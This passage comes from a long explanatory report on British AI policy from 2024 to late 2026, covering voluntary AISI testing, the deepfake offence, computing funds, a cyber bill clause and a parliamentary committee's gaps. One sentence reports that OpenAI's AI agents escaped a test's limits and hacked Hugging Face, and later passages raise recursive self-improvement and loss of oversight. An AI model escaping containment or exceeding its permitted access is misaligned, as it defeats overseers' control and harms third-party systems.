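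Ministers nevertheless cited the bill when peers called for an AI law on 4 June, presenting it as an example of how Britain would support innovation "safely and sustainably" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). The government also accepted the peers' point that regulation and growth "are not a trade-off", which made it harder to cite growth as a reason for having no law.

Kyle had taken the same view in 2024, arguing that the law would help the economy by "ending regulatory uncertainty for AI developers" and strengthening public trust. The best opposing evidence in the 2026 notes is that nearly a third of British AI start-up leaders were considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital, but the narrow bill would not have affected start-ups. It might have discouraged a frontier company from opening a laboratory in London, and ministers published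 no estimate of that risk.

Officials also argued that a law would soon be out of date. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness told a committee that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the direction AI was taking. Donelan had said much the same in 2023. The worry is reasonable, since any fixed threshold of computing power would become outdated, but Parliament often deals with this by putting the duty in an Act and letting ministers update the threshold by regulations. In the Regulating for Growth Bill, the government was seeking flexible powers of this kind to suspend rules. It did not explain why similar powers could not keep rules for frontier developers up to date.

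Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister in the Lords, offered another defence, which dated back to the Conservatives' white paper. She said that regulators who understood their sectors should regulate AI "at the point of use". Ritchie replied in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that this works for some problems, but that the models themselves need safety requirements, including compulsory testing before deployment. A hospital regulator can judge whether a diagnostic tool is accurate, but it cannot find out whether the underlying model could also help a stranger break into a power company's network. Ritchie thought the Seoul commitments could form most of a law, since most frontier companies had already agreed to them.

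No bill for compulsory pre-release testing had come before Parliament when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in mid-2026, so the company that declined AISI's request would have been in the same legal position as under Sunak.

### Deepfakes, data and data centres

The other promise in the manifesto's sentence on AI became law. The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, made it an offence in England and Wales to create a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the maker meant to cause distress, a question the manifesto had left open. The offence took effect on 6 February 2026, almost eight months after the Act passed. Ministers had hurried in January to bring it into force, when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were producing large numbers of sexualised images of women.

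The pledge succeeded where the one on frontier AI failed partly because it was easier to keep. It had cross-party support and built on officials' earlier work. Ministers could add it to a bill that was already going through Parliament, and no powerful company stood to lose much from it.

Kyle set up the Regulatory Innovation Office inside DSIT in October 2024. It began with areas such as drones, engineering biology and AI in healthcare. It had no power over frontier AI developers, although the government witness who doubted "static" regulation named it as part of the alternative.

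Progress on the National Data Library was slower. Clifford recommended that ministers quickly identify at least five valuable public datasets for researchers as part of setting it up, and they agreed in January 2025. That gave the project a first task, but it was well short of the service the manifesto had described.

Taylor Wessing (2024) found no detail on data centres in the first King's Speech. In September 2024 ministers classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, which brings government help in an emergency such as a cyber-attack. This differs from the similarly named planning status that BusinessCloud had reported before the election, because it does not let a developer bypass the local council. In January 2025 ministers announced AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get faster planning decisions and help with power supplies. From January 2026 developers could bypass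 the council by asking for a decision by national government under the regime for major infrastructure. By then Labour had largely kept its promise to remove planning barriers. It was also adding some duties, since the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centres.

### The computing money

In August 2024, within a month of taking office, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects announced by the Conservatives: £800 million for a very large supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a group of machines that academics and small companies can use. Ministers said the Conservatives had announced the projects without setting aside the money, which would mean that much of the computing money in the Conservative manifesto was unfunded.

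Labour then reversed much of the cut. In January 2025 it promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. In June 2025, about ten months after the cut, it revived the Edinburgh supercomputer with up to £750 million, nearly as much as the project had lost.

By June 2026 ministers were citing a different figure, £1.6 billion for "sovereign AI capabilities", made up of £500 million to invest in British AI firms and £1.1 billion for a plan on AI hardware. This total is not comparable with the Conservatives' £1.5 billion, which was for computing clusters, because nearly a third of the £1.6 billion was for stakes in companies.

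## The promises under Andy Burnham, mid-2026 to December 2026

### AI policy without DSIT

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in mid-2026, and by July Jonathan Reynolds was the new business secretary. Burnham abolished DSIT, although Kyle had promised before the election to keep it. Its science and innovation work went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while the Cabinet Office, which co-ordinates the government, took the lead on frontier AI. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister at DSIT, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence, with posts in both departments and the right to attend Cabinet.

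The division soon showed in the government's correspondence. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, sent Narayan a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's AI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She also asked about Matt Clifford, who had written Labour's AI action plan. Clifford had accepted a job at Anthropic, one of the companies Labour had promised to regulate, and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research.

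The science minister, Chris McDonald, answered only the second question. McDonald (2026) wrote that officials had agreed in August to let Clifford do both jobs if he stood aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, but Clifford resigned from ARIA on 6 September. McDonald left the questions about AI safety to Narayan.

### Two launches in September

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) called this the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale but supplied it to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. American testing bodies received the model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic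 reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

In 2024 the Commons science committee had asked ministers to name any company that withheld a model from AISI. This time the public found out from the *Financial Times*. The Cabinet Office said AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", which did not explain why the test had not happened.

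One missed test did not prove that the voluntary system had failed. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, and Anthropic had given the institute a preview of the original Mythos in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested that Anthropic's next launch would show whether skipping the tests was a one-off decision or company policy.

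On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for "every new frontier model". Neither company confirmed the request to Kelly.

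If the report is right, AISI missed these models because of a decision in Washington, and the companies' willingness to co-operate mattered less than British ministers had assumed. The same may be true of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's remark about working with the US government fits that explanation, but the company did not say this was the reason.

AISI could not insist in either case, because testing was still voluntary. Narayan had told Parliament in October 2025, in an answer published by Westminster Brief, that the institute tested models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, said that such an institute "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing. The American lawyer Preston Byrne instead blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, and suggested that the country would get American software earlier without that regulation.

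A law requiring companies to submit models before selling them in Britain might have affected Opus 5.5. Anthropic would have had to refuse the White House's request, break British law or delay the British launch. Such a law would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, since only American organisations could use it at first.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). If these included the models released on 22 September, AISI was testing them within three weeks.

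### A clause in the cyber bill

In a written statement to MPs on 12 October, Narayan also said that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of AI (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). In a speech the same day he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He proposed to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament, but did not revive the AI bill that Starmer's government had dropped.

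That bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It would extend the rules to data centres and to firms that manage other organisations' IT, and make companies report serious attacks within 24 hours.

On 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment on AI, which they presented as a way to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a much larger measure that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refused.

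The two accounts are compatible, because ministers were describing the clause's purpose and Smith was describing the powers it would give them. Suppose an electricity company in Leeds comes to depend on a model built in California. Under Smith's reading, the model and its developer could both count as critical suppliers to an essential service. British officials could then inspect the developer, even though it is overseas and has no power stations.

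The table sets the clause, as Smith and Telecompaper describe it, beside what Labour planned in 2024.

| | Labour's plans in 2024 | The clause of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | The few that develop the most powerful models | AI suppliers that essential services depend on, in any country |
| Government access to models | Companies would hand models to AISI, in one reported version of the bill | Government could inspect companies and test their systems |
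| Companies' own tests | Voluntary commitments would become binding | Government could require tests |
| Safety data | Companies would have to release it | No general duty reported |
| Release of a new model | No reported power to stop it | No reported power to stop it |
| AISI | A statutory footing | No reported change |
| Penalties | Never specified | Sanctions |

The clause goes further on inspection and sanctions than anything Labour had described in 2024. But whether it covers a model depends on who uses it, whereas the manifesto's pledge depended on how powerful the model was. The clause could cover a modest model that ran a water company's pumps but miss an extremely capable one that no British hospital or power company used. A model also becomes a critical supplier's product only after someone has started to rely on it, so the clause would do little to help AISI test a new model before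 its release, unless ministers could use a company's existing products as grounds for examining its next one.

Much would depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act. The government planned to consult industry and write these rules later, so it was asking MPs to approve the powers before they knew how ministers would use them. Parliament can normally accept or reject such rules but not amend them.

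Smith complained that the government had tabled the clause at the last stage where it could make substantial changes, which probably left only one day, 26 October, to examine it properly. The complaint has merit, because Labour had promised a public consultation on frontier AI in July 2024, never held one, and then added its furthest-reaching power over AI companies late in the passage of a bill on another subject. But Smith exaggerated in writing that the British state would be able to regulate AI for the first time, since regulators already applied data protection and other laws to it.

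Separate amendments to the same bill, published on 24 August, would let ministers order businesses in critical sectors to stop buying from a technology supplier on national security grounds, without having to name the supplier publicly (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Ministers could use this power to keep an AI company's model out of a power station, but the rest of the country could go on using it.

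The bill had not become law by 30 November. That day, the government said it "will pass" the bill and would table a further amendment that would commit it to review whether the new rules should cover government services.

### The committee's ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, wanted more than a clause about cyber security. Byrne had written to Narayan in September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without promising a law or ruling one out.

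The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI security risks on 13 October. It heard first from former employees who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, followed on 18 November.

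The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to obtain a model and to restrict or halt its deployment. Neither power would be much use without the other. If AISI had a right to examine models but nobody could stop a release, it might discover that a model could help someone attack a hospital's computers and be unable to prevent its launch. Without that right, ministers with the power to stop a release would have to rely on evidence the company chose to give them.

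The power to stop a release would also have gone beyond anything reported of Kyle's bill.

Timing matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Once that happens, the company cannot recall the copies as it could withdraw a model from its own servers. The committee identified weak safeguards on these releases as a separate gap, and noted that Chinese developers were producing more and more open-weight models.

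Other gaps concerned what companies do before they release a model, such as letting their own staff use it. AISI could not have closed these gaps by testing finished products, however good its access. The committee also wanted companies to be required to report incidents and whistleblowers to be better protected.

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the committee accepted that they were beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Ministers could stop a company from offering a model in Britain, but not from releasing it in California, where a criminal could use it to attack British targets. The committee therefore also called for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure an international convention on AI safety.

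The Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a more drastic proposal in September, a private member's bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Jones reported that it would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor possible precursors. Like Lord Holmes's bill before the election, it had little prospect of passing without the government's support.

### Burnham's four principles

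Burnham responded to some of these concerns on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons committees question the prime minister. He had received a letter from AISI the day before, and he read out its warning that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI called this conclusion highly uncertain.

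The prime minister was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the rise in reports could reflect victims becoming better at recognising AI, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

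Burnham proposed four principles for AI. People must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

Byrne welcomed the principles, which he said echoed his committee's report. Both included reporting and independent checks, but the committee wanted British law to require them, while Burnham wanted an international agreement, which he called the Manchester Compact. Until there was an agreement, he was relying on persuasion. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that he "asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible" and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.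 He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and cited another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

An exchange of letters that same week showed the limits of persuasion. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had examined how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic had removed parts of METR's report before publication, and Byrne asked why. Pip White, who ran Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White would not give it to the committee and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

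Anthropic had let an outside evaluator examine it, though no British law required this, and it broadly agreed with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But Anthropic also decided how much of the evidence Parliament could see. White added that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. White did not say whether Britain should pass such a law.

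### Would a law cost Britain access?

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that Britain should not legislate to slow or regulate frontier AI. He said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. His main worry was that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it legislated (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*). Days earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

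Taken literally, the claim that no country could pass such a law is wrong. Parliament can legislate for products sold in Britain, as Byrne pointed out, and the EU has legislated for its own market. Reynolds presumably meant that a British law would achieve little alone, because the main contest was between the United States and China. That argument is stronger, but it applies better to slowing AI development worldwide than to examining a model before British companies use it.

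The argument about access combines the risk that British customers might have to wait for new models with the risk that AISI might no longer see them early. The *Guardian* reported that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. Losing early access is probably the greater risk, since companies earn money from British customers but give AISI early access largely as a favour.

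Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases for customers in the UK and 11% for those in the EU, compared with the United States. She attributes the British delays to "regulatory friction", but the percentages do not show that this was the cause. Britain had no law on frontier models, so such a law cannot have caused the delays. Other rules, such as those on data protection, may have contributed, but so may commercial priorities or American policy.

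The comparison with the EU is more useful to Reynolds, because the EU has a law on general-purpose models and companies held back more releases there. But the gap is four percentage points, and the EU differs from Britain in many other ways. Even if the AI Act caused the whole gap, about nine in ten releases still reached the EU on time. That is some evidence against the fear of being cut off, although the percentage counts a minor update the same as a major new model, and a week's delay the same as a permanent refusal.

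Events in 2026 also weaken the case for keeping the system voluntary. In June the United States temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and in September the White House reportedly asked companies to hold back models from AISI. Britain had no frontier AI law that could have provoked either decision. Reynolds could reply that these events show how much Britain depends on US goodwill, and that a law might make matters worse. He may be right, but the voluntary system had not protected Britain's access either.

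His position is also hard to reconcile with the government's cyber bill. If Smith has read the October clause correctly, ministers were seeking a power to make foreign AI companies test their models and to penalise those that refused. A company that would leave Britain to avoid a compulsory test before release might object to that power too. Ministers could answer that the clause is narrower, because it protects essential services and need not delay a launch. But they would then have to explain why a duty limited to models sold in Britain would be so much more dangerous.
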